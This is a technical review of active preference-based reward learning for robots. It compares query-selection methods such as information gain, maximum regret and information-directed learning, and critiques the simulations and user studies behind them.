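At the end of the driving and tossing sessions, participants watched two trajectories, one optimised for the weights each method had learned, and rated their agreement with the statement "Trajectory A better aligns with my preferences than trajectory B". The ratings favoured information gain on both tasks (p < 0.05). Bıyık and colleagues left the Fetch arm out of this test because optimising its trajectories would have taken too much computation. In their description, trajectory A always comes from information gain. If participants saw the same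 labels, a general tendency to agree with statements may have raised the ratings in its favour.

The study had no random-query arm, so, like the simulations, it only shows which of the two active scores is better.

### Queries against demonstrations

The keyboard study by Bıyık and colleagues had 15 participants, six of whom had worked with robots before. The Fetch arm had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each participant trained it both with five demonstrations and with one demonstration followed by 15 queries chosen by volume removal. The order varied between participants. The robot then learned a policy in simulation from each reward function and ran each policy three times in a setting that differed from the training one.

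Participants judged that the robot trained with queries did the task better, and they preferred that system for training a robot in future (p < 0.05 for both). The robot trained on demonstrations alone often did not try to reach the goal. Bıyık and colleagues found that in several cases it had learned to avoid the block too strongly. In one test setting, the block was closer than in training, and the learned reward was then higher for staying away from it than for reaching the goal.

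Although many participants struggled to steer the arm, they did not rate the system with queries as easier to use (p = 0.297). One likely reason is the 45-second wait for each query, which added up to more than 11 minutes and drew complaints from several participants. Another participant found it "tricky to understand" what the queries were about. With only 15 people, the result also does not rule out a real difference in either direction.

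This study had no random-query arm either. A third system, with one demonstration and 15 random pairs, would have provided one without making participants wait.

### A flexible curve instead of a weighted sum

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, more of a feature is always better or always worse. This model can't represent a passenger who prefers 65 mph to both 55 and 75 unless somebody adds a suitable feature, such as the distance from 65. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) instead lets the reward be any smooth function of the features. It represents the belief about that function by a Gaussian process, which is like a flexible curve with a band of uncertainty around it. The band is narrow near trajectories the person has compared and wide elsewhere.

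Before the first answer, the rewards of any set of trajectories have a joint normal distribution with mean zero. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the rewards of two trajectories vary together:

$$k(\Psi_i, \Psi_j) = \exp\left(-\theta\,\lVert \Psi_i - \Psi_j \rVert^2\right)$$

Here $\Psi$ is a trajectory's feature vector and $\theta$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With $\theta = 1$, trajectories half a unit apart have a correlation of 0.78, and those two units apart have a correlation of 0.02. An answer about one trajectory therefore changes the reward estimates for its neighbours but hardly affects those for distant trajectories. The full kernel also subtracts a term that fixes the reward of one reference point at zero, since answers depend only on differences in reward.

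The choice model resembles Bradley-Terry but uses the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ in place of the logistic curve:

$$P(\text{picks } A) = \Phi\left(\frac{R(A) - R(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Multiplying the starting belief by such probabilities gives a distribution that is no longer normal. The program therefore uses a Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable reward values and fits a normal distribution around them using the curvature at the peak. For any two trajectories, this gives the expected difference in reward, $\Delta$, and the variance of that difference, $g$.

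Scoring queries by sampling would be slow here. With a weighted sum, one set of sampled weights serves for every trajectory, but a Gaussian process would need many new samples for each one. A formula with no sampling in it avoids the problem:

$$I \approx h\left(\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + g}}\right)\right) - \sqrt{\frac{c}{c + g}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2(c + g)}\right), \qquad c = \pi \ln 2 \cdot \sigma^2$$

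The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. The second term approximates the person's uncertainty, averaged over the belief.

If $\sigma = 1$ and the robot has received no answers, then, leaving aside the reference point, a pair half a unit apart has $g = 0.44$ and is worth 0.09 bits, while a pair two units apart has $g = 1.96$ and is worth 0.27 bits. The more distant pair would be worth only 0.11 bits if the robot already expected the first option to be better by 3, with the same variance. A pair of identical trajectories has $\Delta = 0$ and $g = 0$, so it is worth 0 bits.

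The formula above corrects an apparent slip in both the 2020 paper and its journal version, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), where the second term assumes half as much noise variance as the first. As printed, the formula assigns 0.16 bits to a query when the robot already knows that the rewards differ by exactly $\sigma$, even though it could learn nothing from the answer. If the software has the same slip, the experiments tested a slightly distorted form of information gain.

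In simulations with five users per task, active queries led to much faster learning than random ones on driving, tossing and swimming. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process also learned better than the weighted-sum model. When the true reward was a weighted sum, the simpler model learned faster, because the more flexible Gaussian process needs more answers, especially when there are many features. The Gaussian process caught up on driving and tossing, but even after 200 queries it had not caught up on swimming, which has ten features.

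Bıyık and colleagues also point out that the choice of test questions can hide the benefit of active selection. Random control inputs mostly produce dull behaviour, such as a car creeping forwards and backwards. If the test set consists mainly of such trajectories, a learner trained on random pairs can appear to do as well as an active one or better. The researchers therefore used test trajectories that were well spread out in feature space.

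The journal version adds a variant for designers who need only the best trajectory. One option in every query is the trajectory that currently looks best, and the program picks the other by information gain. In 50 simulations per task, the variant reduced regret fastest at first on driving and swimming. After more answers, the original method had lower regret on driving, presumably because the variant explores too little in regions it has estimated to be poor. Random queries were clearly worst at finding good trajectories.

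### Fifteen informative answers against fifteen random ones

The same researchers ran a user study that did include a random-query arm. Ten people, aged 19 to 28, taught a Fetch robot a form of mini-golf with eight targets. Each participant privately gave each target a different score from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations. It learned a reward over only two features, the speed and angle of its shot.

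Every participant answered 50 queries in shuffled order. Information gain selected 15 queries for a Gaussian process reward and 15 for a weighted-sum reward. Another 15 were random pairs for a second Gaussian process, and the remaining five were random pairs used as a test set. Afterwards, the robot played the best shot according to each learned reward, and participants rated each shot from 1 to 9.

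| Reward model | Queries | Accuracy on test answers | Rating of the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Information gain | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum | Information gain | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The first row is significantly better than each of the others on both measures (p < 0.05). The top two rows differ only in how the program selected the queries. The test pairs were also random, so the test did not put the random arm at a disadvantage.

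Still, the study is small, with ten people and five test queries each. Of the 50 predictions, the active learner got 37 right and the random one 31. The result rests on that difference of six predictions and a 1.8-point difference in the ratings. Because every method stopped at 15 answers, we also can't tell from the study how many random answers would have matched 15 active ones. The data saving depends on that number, which could be 20 or 60.

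The bottom row shows that active selection did not make up for an unsuitable reward model. A weighted sum of speed and angle always scores highest near a corner of the robot's range, so it cannot represent a preference for a target in the middle. Even after fifteen answers to well-chosen queries, its predictions were no better than those of a flexible model trained on random pairs. In this task, choosing a suitable reward model mattered at least as much as choosing the queries.

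The participants also had unusually well-defined preferences, because they had written down a score for each target before they began. People who are still working out what they want would probably answer less consistently.

### Gaits that the wearer can tolerate

An exoskeleton gait can be informative to test but make its wearer feel unsafe, a problem that doesn't arise with a missed golf shot. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) used a Gaussian process to learn people's gait preferences for Atalante, an exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs. Earlier work had searched for each person's best gait, but Li and colleagues wanted to map preferences over the whole range of gaits, which risks exposing the wearer to many bad ones.

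They varied step length, step duration and how far the pelvis rolls and pitches, which gave 1,750 possible gaits. After each gait, the wearer labelled it "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good" and could also say whether it was better than the previous one. Because each gait was compared with the one before it, each trial required only one new walk. The label provides up to two bits of information in addition to the comparison's one, and helps locate the boundary of the region of intolerable gaits.

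The program considers a gait only if

$$\hat f(a) + \lambda\,\hat\sigma(a) > b_1$$

where $\hat f$ is the gait's estimated reward, $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that estimate, and $b_1$ is the border between "very bad" and "bad". Among 500 gaits drawn at random for each trial, it picks the most informative one that passes. The sign of $\lambda$ decides who gets the benefit of the doubt. Suppose the border is at 0 and a gait has an estimate of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. At $\lambda = 0.45$ the sum is 0.07, so the wearer may have to try the gait. At $\lambda = -0.45$ it is −0.47, and the program rules the gait out.

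In simulation, a setting of −0.45 reduced the number of very bad gaits and predicted preferences among the tolerable ones about as well as unrestricted selection did. The experiment with people used the more permissive +0.45, so wearers still tried some unpleasant gaits, and the program had to learn partly from these which gaits to avoid. Li and colleagues accept this because wearers can tolerate an occasional uncomfortable gait, whereas most research on safe exploration treats every violation as catastrophic.

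Three people without disabilities each tried 30 gaits for training and 10 for validation. All three disliked the smallest pelvis roll and pitch but disagreed about step length and duration. Most of the predicted labels in the validation trials were within one category of the wearer's own labels. This is a weak test because the researchers left out gaits they expected to be very bad, and a program that always predicted "neutral" would be within one category of "bad", "neutral" and "good".

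The study did not compare information gain with random selection or any other method of choosing queries. It shows that a program can choose queries by information gain under a comfort constraint, and that 30 trials produce a usable first map. Li and colleagues say that firm conclusions would require more trials and participants with paraplegia, the device's intended users.

### What a question tells the person

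People infer what a robot knows from the questions it asks. Suppose a robot has already learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might pair a low path that ends at the stack with a high path that ends somewhere else. The answer will settle the height, but the person watching will think the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, tried to correct this false impression.

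They summarise what the robot has learned in a vector $z^*$. It contains the mean and standard deviation of each feature, taken over the trajectories that would be best under the robot's current belief. They then assume that people expect questions to look like the robot's knowledge:

$$P(Q \mid z) \propto \exp\left(-\lVert (\mu_Q, \sigma_Q) - z \rVert^2\right)$$

where $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the mean and standard deviation of the features across the options shown. In the dishes example, let the robot be certain that the distance from the stack should be 0, and let its belief about height have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. A pair that stacks correctly at heights 0.2 and 0.8 matches this exactly, so the exponential is 1. If the second option instead ends one unit from the stack, the value falls to 0.61. After three such questions it is 0.22, and the person's impression is drifting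 away from what the robot knows.

The remedy adds this to the score of a query:

$$\max_{Q}\; I(w; q \mid Q) + \lambda\, b_H(z^*)$$

Here $b_H(z^*)$ is the probability that a person who remembers the last few questions would assign to the robot's actual state of knowledge, and $\lambda$ now sets its weight. Information gain shrinks as the robot learns, so the second term gradually becomes dominant and the questions come to resemble the learned behaviour.

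In an online survey of 50 people, participants watched questions chosen purely to reveal the robot's knowledge and correctly identified which features it was unsure about (p < 0.001). A second survey of 50 people found no significant difference between questions that revealed everything at once and questions that dealt with one feature at a time. There were only three features, so this result might not hold for more complicated tasks.

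Ten people then taught a Fetch arm three tasks. For each task, they answered eight questions chosen by pure information gain and eight chosen by the combined score. They rated the combined score's questions as easier, more revealing and better focused (p < 0.01 for each). Their ratings of the learned behaviour did not differ significantly between the two methods (p = 0.233), so the study detected no loss in learning from asking clearer questions.

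The researchers then tested whether this understanding is useful with a second group of ten participants. On one task, they secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. With information gain alone, participants were unsure whether the robot had learned any of the three preferences, but with the combined score they recognised that it had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup.

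On the other task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, up to a limit of twelve questions. The robot was usually ready after two to four. With the combined score, people stopped after about six. With pure information gain, they answered all twelve because they never became confident that the robot had learned. Showing people what the robot had learned saved about half the answers, entirely because they knew when to stop. An automatic stopping rule might save as many, but people would have to trust that the robot was ready.

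Habibian and colleagues included random questions only in their simulations. The simulated person found out no more about the robot's learning from informative questions than from random ones, and the robot learned no more from questions chosen only to reveal its learning than from random ones. More recently, *Asking Smarter Questions* tried a more direct remedy with human participants, naming the relevant feature before the queries begin.

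### Options that people can read

The user study in *CRED* (2026) shows that a high information score is not enough when people find the trajectories hard to interpret. Twenty-five people from a university campus answered six queries per task with each of three methods. The researchers told them what to prefer, such as keeping a cup of coffee away from electronics or a delivery robot off asphalt. This let the researchers compare the learned reward with a true one, but it meant that participants weren't expressing their own preferences.

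*CRED* designs both the trajectories and the environment. The second method also selects by information gain, but from random trajectories in randomly varied environments. The third shows behaviour based on the current average estimate of the weights, with some random exploration. The table gives medians.

| Method | Reward correlation, tabletop | Reward correlation, navigation | Mental workload | Ease of choosing (1–7) |
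|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CRED* | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
| Information gain over random trajectories | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Average estimate with exploration | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

*CRED* was significantly better than both alternatives, except in tabletop accuracy, where its lead over the second method was not significant. The second method chose the most informative pair from a set of random trajectories, and the third generated its pairs from what it had learned so far, so no method in the comparison chose its queries at random.

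With simulated users, the second method was competitive with *CRED* on navigation. Its random trajectories did not have to reach the goal, so they covered a wider variety of features, which helps simulated users because they read features directly. With people, who had to work out what each strange route meant, the method fell behind *CRED*, so the ranking from simulated users was misleading.

*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) replaces active sampling with random sampling and keeps the rest of its system fixed, but it does so in simulation. The golf study, which had ten participants, remains the most direct evidence from people teaching robots.

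### Waiting and effort

Counting answers leaves out the time a person spends waiting for the next question. For the Gaussian process, searching every pair from 1,000 stored trajectories took about 83 seconds per query, while drawing a random pair took well under a millisecond. Active selection therefore shortens a session only if it saves enough answers to pay for the computation. If a query takes $t_c$ seconds to choose and $t_a$ seconds to watch and answer, the random learner must need more than

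$$\frac{t_c + t_a}{t_a}$$

times as many answers before the active one finishes sooner.

In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 people designing signals for a robot took an average of 27 seconds to answer each query, which is a realistic value for $t_a$. With that value, the break-even ratio is 2.7 for the 45-second wait in the keyboard study and 4.1 for the Gaussian process. The golf study does not establish whether active selection saves that much.

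The variant that fixes one option as the current best takes 0.12 seconds to select each query, because it searches 1,000 trajectories instead of half a million pairs. Choosing queries in batches also shortens the wait. Computation time matters less when each trial is slow or tiring. An exoskeleton wearer, for example, must walk in every gait, so a minute's wait for a better-chosen gait is reasonable.

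The signal-design study also measured a quicker kind of input. In a second interface, people browsed the robot's possible behaviours and tried out whichever looked appealing. Each action took nine seconds on average. People spent longer with this interface than with the first (654 seconds against 415) but produced far more data. The researchers used these choices to learn features for later preference queries. One such action may well be less informative than an answer to a carefully chosen question, but a person can provide three of them in the time that one answer takes.

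## Tests that judge the reward by the behaviour it produces

Most of the experiments so far measured how close the learned weights came to the true ones, or how well they predicted further answers. A passenger cares about how the car drives, and many different weights lead to the same driving. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, 2020) drew 3,000 random weight vectors in the driving simulator and measured how far each was from a user's true weights and how much worse the resulting path was for that user. The weight errors were spread evenly over their range, but the path errors clustered at a few values, even though the car's controls are continuous.

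A robot that chooses queries by information gain ignores whether the answer will change how it behaves once deployed. Suppose a car learns in a simulated city with trams, and its reward has a third weight, for keeping off the tram tracks. The passenger lives in a town without trams. The car does not know whether the passenger is hurried or cautious, or whether they mind the tracks, and it considers all four combinations equally likely. The passenger's answer to a query about the tracks would match their preference 95% of the time, so that query is worth 0.714 bits. Their answer to a query about speed would match 90% of the time, so that query is worth 0.531 bits. The car therefore asks about the tracks, even though the answer cannot change how it drives in the passenger's town.

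Ellis and colleagues object to this waste. They call information gain "flawed" because of it in only one of the two versions of their paper.

### Rewards that would be costly to confuse

Wilde, Kulić and Smith propose asking about pairs of reward functions that the robot could confuse at great cost. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Let $P$ be the cheapest path under weights $w^P$, and $Q$ the cheapest under $w^Q$. The regret of $P$ under $w^Q$ is

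$$r(w^P, w^Q) = \frac{c(P, w^Q)}{c(Q, w^Q)}$$

A value of 1.3 means that a person with weights $w^Q$ would find path $P$ 30% more costly than their own best path. The robot adds the regret in both directions, multiplies by the probability of each weight vector, and shows the person the two paths with the highest result:

$$\max_{w^P,\,w^Q}\; b(w^P)\,b(w^Q)\,\bigl[r(w^P, w^Q) + r(w^Q, w^P)\bigr]$$

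For rewards, Ellis and colleagues replace each ratio with a difference, the reward a person loses when the robot follows the other person's best trajectory. To apply this to the three passengers from the first section, we give the car a third trajectory, C (speed 0.75, room 0.6), as a compromise between A (0.9, 0.3) and B (0.5, 0.8). The hurried passenger's best trajectory is then A, the even passenger's is C and the cautious passenger's is B.

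| Passengers confused | Trajectories shown | Reward lost in each direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and cautious | A and B | 0.22 + 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Hurried and even | A and C | 0.06 + 0.075 | 0.135 |
| Even and cautious | C and B | 0.025 + 0.11 | 0.135 |

If the three passengers are equally likely, the car compares A with B. But if earlier answers have reduced the hurried passenger's probability to 0.1 and left 0.45 for each of the others, the weighted totals are 0.024 for A and B and 0.027 for C and B, so the car compares C with B. Two weight vectors with the same best trajectory have a total of zero, so the car never asks a question to distinguish them.

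The ratio version as printed is flawed because comparing a weight vector with itself gives a ratio of 1 in each direction instead of 0. If one vector has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.2, pairing the first with itself, which shows the same path twice, scores 0.6 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.72. Comparing the two vectors, when mistaking either for the other would raise the cost by half, scores only 0.6 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.36. A program can avoid this flaw by excluding pairs of the same vector or subtracting 1 from each ratio. In their driving experiments, Wilde and colleagues used a form that is zero for identical paths.

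They compared maximum regret with information gain over ten queries, repeating each task 200 times with simulated users. They measured path error, the fraction by which the learned path's true cost exceeds the lowest possible cost. In the four-feature driving task, information gain estimated the weights more accurately, but the resulting paths were about equally good. Maximum regret had the lower path error from the second query to the eighth, and information gain had a slightly lower error at the end.

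The methods performed differently when the driving task used a longer list of features, including lateral acceleration and distance travelled. Information gain made little progress after the sixth query and finished with a median path error of about 5%. With maximum regret, three quarters of the runs were very close to the best path by the eighth query. In another task, a mobile robot crossed a floor with 18 zones that a user wanted it to seek or avoid, which gave the reward 19 weights. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five queries, while information gain still had an average error of about 15% after eight. Both methods had equally poor weight errors in this task, so comparing only the weights would not have shown this difference.

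In the driving tasks, maximum regret chose from 200 optimal paths and information gain chose from 500,000 pairs of random paths. The choice of pool probably doesn't explain the result, because Wilde and colleagues found no difference when they used the optimal paths for information gain, and both methods shared a pool in the zone task. Maximum regret also produced easier questions. In the four-feature task, the simulated user picked the better path with an average probability of 0.94 under maximum regret and 0.84 under information gain. Paths that are best under conflicting rewards tend to differ a lot in cost, which makes the choice clearer.

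The method needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for any weights. For the zone robot, a search over a grid of possible movements finds the best path in reasonable time. For the car, the optimiser sometimes returned poor paths, so Wilde and colleagues had to check each one against a table of sampled alternatives. They did not test the method on people.

### Differences between the best policies

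*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) uses information gain to find out which behaviour is best, rather than to learn the whole reward function. Its example is a robot that collects food for a person and can make only four moves. The robot doesn't know how much the person likes each of four foods, but under any plausible preferences the best route is one of the same two. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so only the values of the apple and the corn can affect the choice. The robot therefore asks two questions instead of the four it would need to learn every value.

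The general method works with policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. The program samples reward functions from its belief and finds a good policy for each. It then picks the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, and asks the query that gives the most information about that difference:

$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi, \pi'} H\bigl(G(\pi) - G(\pi')\bigr), \qquad Q^* = \arg\max_{Q}\; I\bigl(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\, q \mid Q\bigr)$$

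Here $G(\pi)$ is the total reward the robot expects from policy $\pi$. If the belief is Gaussian, the most informative query is the one that leaves the smallest variance in the difference in $G$ between the two policies. Suppose one route collects the apple and the other the corn, and the robot's belief about each food's reward has a variance of 1. The difference in reward between the routes then has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple lowers that variance to 1, while an exact rating of the cherry leaves it at 2.

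Lindner and colleagues reject asking directly which policy is best, because a program cannot track a probability for every possible policy and because the answer hardly matters when several policies are almost equally good.

The method was tested on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. For these queries, a simulated expert rated clips of behaviour instead of comparing them. The table shows the average regret after 20 queries.

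| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information-directed, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Information-directed, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries by information gain about the reward did no better than random selection here. Its queries covered the whole corridor, including stretches that the current policies never reached. The information-directed learner started with queries about clips near the starting point and moved further along as its policy improved. Its policies were much better, although its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall.

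The corridor may be an especially favourable test for the method. In the driving simulator, where the queries were comparisons of trajectories, its advantage over ordinary information gain was small. Lindner and colleagues also built a version with a neural-network reward and ran it on eight standard movement tasks, using 1,400 simulated comparisons for each. On average it learned good policies faster than random selection or information gain, but on a few tasks it did worse than random selection. The main drawback is computing time, since runs with the swimming robot took about 40 hours when the program updated the candidate policies every time, compared with two to three hours for the simpler methods.

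*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses separate acquisition functions for two goals, learning the reward and producing a good policy. It proves a regret bound for the second function. The learner in its gridworld experiments asks an expert to demonstrate actions, so the bound does not cover preference queries.

### Similarity between two plausible rewards

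Ellis and colleagues want a score that needs no planner and works for goals other than finding the best trajectory. The designer supplies a function $f(w, w')$ that is high when two reward functions agree in whatever respect matters. Ideally, the robot would choose the query that is expected to make its belief most similar to the true reward. It doesn't know the true reward, but its belief describes what that reward might be. A second weight vector $w'$, drawn from the same belief, can therefore stand in for the truth:

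$$G_f(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_{w,\,w' \sim b(\cdot \mid q, Q)}\bigl[f(w, w')\bigr]\Bigr]$$

As with information gain, Bayes' rule saves the program from drawing new samples for every possible answer. The updated beliefs in $w$ and $w'$ each have $\bar p(q)$ in the denominator, so their product has $\bar p(q)^2$. Averaging over the answers multiplies each term by $\bar p(q)$, which leaves

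$$G_f(Q) = \sum_{q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,\,w'}\bigl[P(q \mid Q, w)\,P(q \mid Q, w')\,f(w, w')\bigr]}{\bar p(q)}$$

Both expectations now use the current belief. With $M$ samples, the estimate is

$$G_f(Q) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{q} \frac{\sum_{m}\sum_{n} P(q \mid Q, w_m)\,P(q \mid Q, w_n)\,f(w_m, w_n)}{\sum_{j} P(q \mid Q, w_j)}$$

With 100 samples, the program can compute the 10,000 pairwise similarities once per round and reuse them for every candidate. Scoring a candidate still takes more arithmetic than computing its information gain, because the score is a sum over pairs of samples.

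In the tram example, let $f$ be 1 if two reward functions produce the same driving in the passenger's town and 0 otherwise. Two draws from the initial belief agree with probability 0.5. The query about the tracks leaves this probability unchanged. The query about speed shifts the belief to 90–10 one way or the other, which raises the probability to $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so the car asks about speed.

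Ellis and colleagues try three measures of similarity. One uses predicted answers. For a set of reference queries, it adds up the log-probability that each reward function assigns to the options the other prefers:

$$f_{\text{LL}}(w, w') = \sum_{Q} \Bigl[\log P\bigl(\text{option } w' \text{ prefers} \mid Q, w\bigr) + \log P\bigl(\text{option } w \text{ prefers} \mid Q, w'\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Another is the negative of the EPIC distance, which Gleave and others published in 2021. It puts each reward function into a standard form before comparing them, which removes differences that can never change the best policy. The remaining measure, the $\rho$-projection, describes a reward function by the probabilities with which a Boltzmann chooser would pick each of $N$ reference trajectories:

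$$\rho(w) = \frac{\bigl[e^{R_w(\xi_1)}, \ldots, e^{R_w(\xi_N)}\bigr]}{\sum_{i} e^{R_w(\xi_i)}}, \qquad f_\rho(w, w') = -\lVert \rho(w) - \rho(w') \rVert$$

The reference queries and trajectories should come from where the robot will work. If no reference trajectory goes near a tram track, the tram weight adds the same amount to every reference trajectory's reward. It then cancels out of both the log-likelihood measure and the $\rho$-projection, so asking about it gains nothing under either.

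Information gain is a special case of this score. Let $f$ be $\log b(w \mid q, Q)$, the logarithm of the updated belief in $w$. This does not depend on $w'$, so the average over $w'$ is just $\bar p(q)$, which cancels the denominator:

$$G_f(Q) = \sum_{q} \mathbb{E}_{w}\bigl[P(q \mid Q, w)\,\log b(w \mid q, Q)\bigr] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[H(w \mid q, Q)\bigr]$$

The entropy before the answer is the same for every query, so maximising this expression maximises information gain. Ellis and colleagues describe this as "slightly abusing the notation", since this $f$ depends on the answers and does not compare two reward functions. For a finite list of candidates, a more natural choice is to set $f$ to 1 when $w = w'$ and 0 otherwise. The robot then maximises the expected probability that two draws from its updated belief are the same. This is similar to maximising information gain, because that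 probability is highest, and entropy lowest, when the belief settles on one candidate.

The greedy rule would also have the 63% guarantee if the expected similarity were adaptive submodular. Ellis and colleagues do not show this for any of their three measures.

### Learning in one place for use in another

Ellis and colleagues tested the score on reward transfer, where a robot learns a reward in one setting and uses it in another. Simulated users answered all the queries.

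| Task | Setting for queries | Setting for use | Unknown parameters | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic trajectories | 15 normally distributed features | 10 of the features have a different distribution | 15 weights | 50 |
| Feeding a patient | Sawyer arm | Jaco arm | Where to hold the spoon | 100 |
| Quality of Reddit comments | Forum for veterinary questions | Forum for philosophy questions | Weights on features such as sentiment and readability | 50 |

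In the synthetic task, the variants based on log-likelihood and the $\rho$-projection both clearly beat information gain on both measures, and each did best on its own measure. In the feeding task, the reward was the negative distance from the spoon to a hidden goal, and all three variants beat information gain on all three measures. The EPIC variant was tested only in this task because it needs individual states and actions.

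The Reddit task used real comments but randomly drawn weights, so it doesn't reflect anyone's opinion of good writing. Both variants again beat information gain. The log-likelihood variant finished ahead even on the $\rho$-projection measure, after trailing early on. Ellis and colleagues suspect greedy selection is responsible.

These results support choosing queries for the intended use, but the synthetic task is a weaker illustration of wasted questions than it might appear. In the intended-use setting, ten features take values very close to −1 or +1 with equal probability. Their mean and variance are almost the same as before, so all ten still matter, and any gain from the new score there did not come from ignoring irrelevant features. The experiments also lack a random baseline and don't compare the score with maximum regret or information-directed learning.

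In their introduction, Ellis and colleagues write that they outperform the state of the art "by up to 85%" in learning rewards that transfer. They don't connect this number to a task, a measure or a number of queries, and they report the experiments as curves. The number is best read as the largest improvement on some measure at some point, not as an 85% reduction in the answers a robot needs.

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, do count answers and include random queries. They simulate users of assistive devices such as exoskeletons. A wearer's preferences concern outcomes such as effort, and the program can't predict the outcome of a controller setting until the wearer has tried it. The program therefore learns one model that predicts outcomes from settings and another that predicts preferences from outcomes. Their acquisition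 function, boundary lookahead, favours the trial expected to reduce the average remaining uncertainty over a set of settings for which the program is unsure of the wearer's preference.

With eight outcomes and 30 simulated users, random queries needed 958 answers to reduce the error on held-out pairs to 10%. Information gain needed 563, about 41% fewer, and boundary lookahead needed 413, or 57% fewer. These counts depend heavily on the test, which included many pairs with almost equal rewards. On pairs with larger differences, boundary lookahead reached the same error after about 50 answers. Information gain's advantage shrank as the number of outcomes grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more answers than random queries.

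Park and Collins then used the learned models to choose controller settings. Boundary lookahead and information gain performed about equally when the settings were unrestricted. Boundary lookahead led to better settings when the models were reused under 210 sets of restrictions, each limiting four of the eight settings. The outcome model learned with information gain was also less accurate, so its weaker transfer may come from that model and not from the reward. A car that can compute its own speed and clearance would not have this problem, because it would not need to learn a model of those outcomes.

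### What demonstrations left out

*Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026) still scores queries by information gain but changes the belief used to compute it. People who demonstrate a task can't attend to everything. Someone teaching an arm to carry coffee may steer carefully around a laptop but ignore how close the cup comes to a person. Unless the robot discounts what it learned about that distance, it may use its first queries to correct a wrong weight, as with the poor demonstrations for the Fetch arm.

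The method uses an earlier diagnosis to sort features into those the demonstrator handled well and those they neglected, and a language model to judge which features are irrelevant to the task. The method summarises the belief from the demonstrations as a Gaussian and edits that belief separately for each group. Precision is the inverse of variance, so zero precision means a flat belief.

| Features | Mean of the weights | Precision |
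|---|---|---|
| Well taught | As learned from the demonstrations | As learned |
| Neglected | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | Typical precision of a well-taught feature, times the language model's confidence |

Almost all the remaining uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so the unchanged information gain formula selects queries about them. Editing the belief worked better than the more obvious remedy the researchers also tried, which was to leave the belief alone and maximise information about the neglected weights only.

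The simulations used an arm carrying a utensil near a stove and an arm carrying coffee, with one or two neglected features in each of 20 configurations. To judge behaviour, they measured the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned weights ranked highest. On this measure, the edited belief beat the standard one by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest difference in any configuration was 30.8%, after four queries. When a well-taught feature was wrongly diagnosed as neglected, the robot started worse off because it had discarded good information.

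Twelve people then answered queries for the coffee task, with and without the edited belief and with and without a sentence naming the neglected feature. Each change improved the true reward after ten queries (p < 0.001 for both), and the two together helped most. Participants also found the queries easier with the added sentence, although some disliked concentrating on one feature when they wanted to balance several. The test was favourable because the researchers told participants what to prefer and gave the program the correct list of neglected features.

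The simulations suggest that naming the feature helps only up to a point. When only one feature needed attention, performance with the explanation peaked early and then declined. A person who considers only the distance to a human gives no information about how much that distance matters compared with the distance to the laptop.

In a kitchen test, a real robot arm carried a knife past a cat and a stove. The researchers learned the reward in simulation from ten simulated answers and ran only the best trajectories on the arm. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, standard information gain and random queries both produced trajectories that took the knife closer to the cat than those from the edited belief.

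### When nobody knows where the robot will work

Information gain requires only a belief and a choice model. A designer who uses maximum regret must also choose the environment in which the robot plans, and one who uses the score of Ellis and colleagues must specify which behaviour matters and where. If either choice is wrong, the robot may skip the question it most needs to ask. Suppose the passenger from the town without trams visits a city. The car that asked about the tracks can predict with 95% confidence whether this passenger minds them, while the car that asked about speed has no information about this. An unnecessary question takes perhaps half a minute of the passenger's time, which may matter little compared with a serious mistake in the city.

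Wilde and colleagues' data give this reply some support. They checked whether an estimate that produced a good path in one situation also did so in others. In the four-feature driving task, path error in training had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in new traffic situations, while weight error in training had a correlation of 0.28. For the robot crossing the marked zones, neither error in training predicted performance on other routes. A zone affects only routes that pass near it, so learning the best path between two points shows little about the rest of the floor. Lindner and colleagues also concede that their method may not be best for a reward model that has to generalise.

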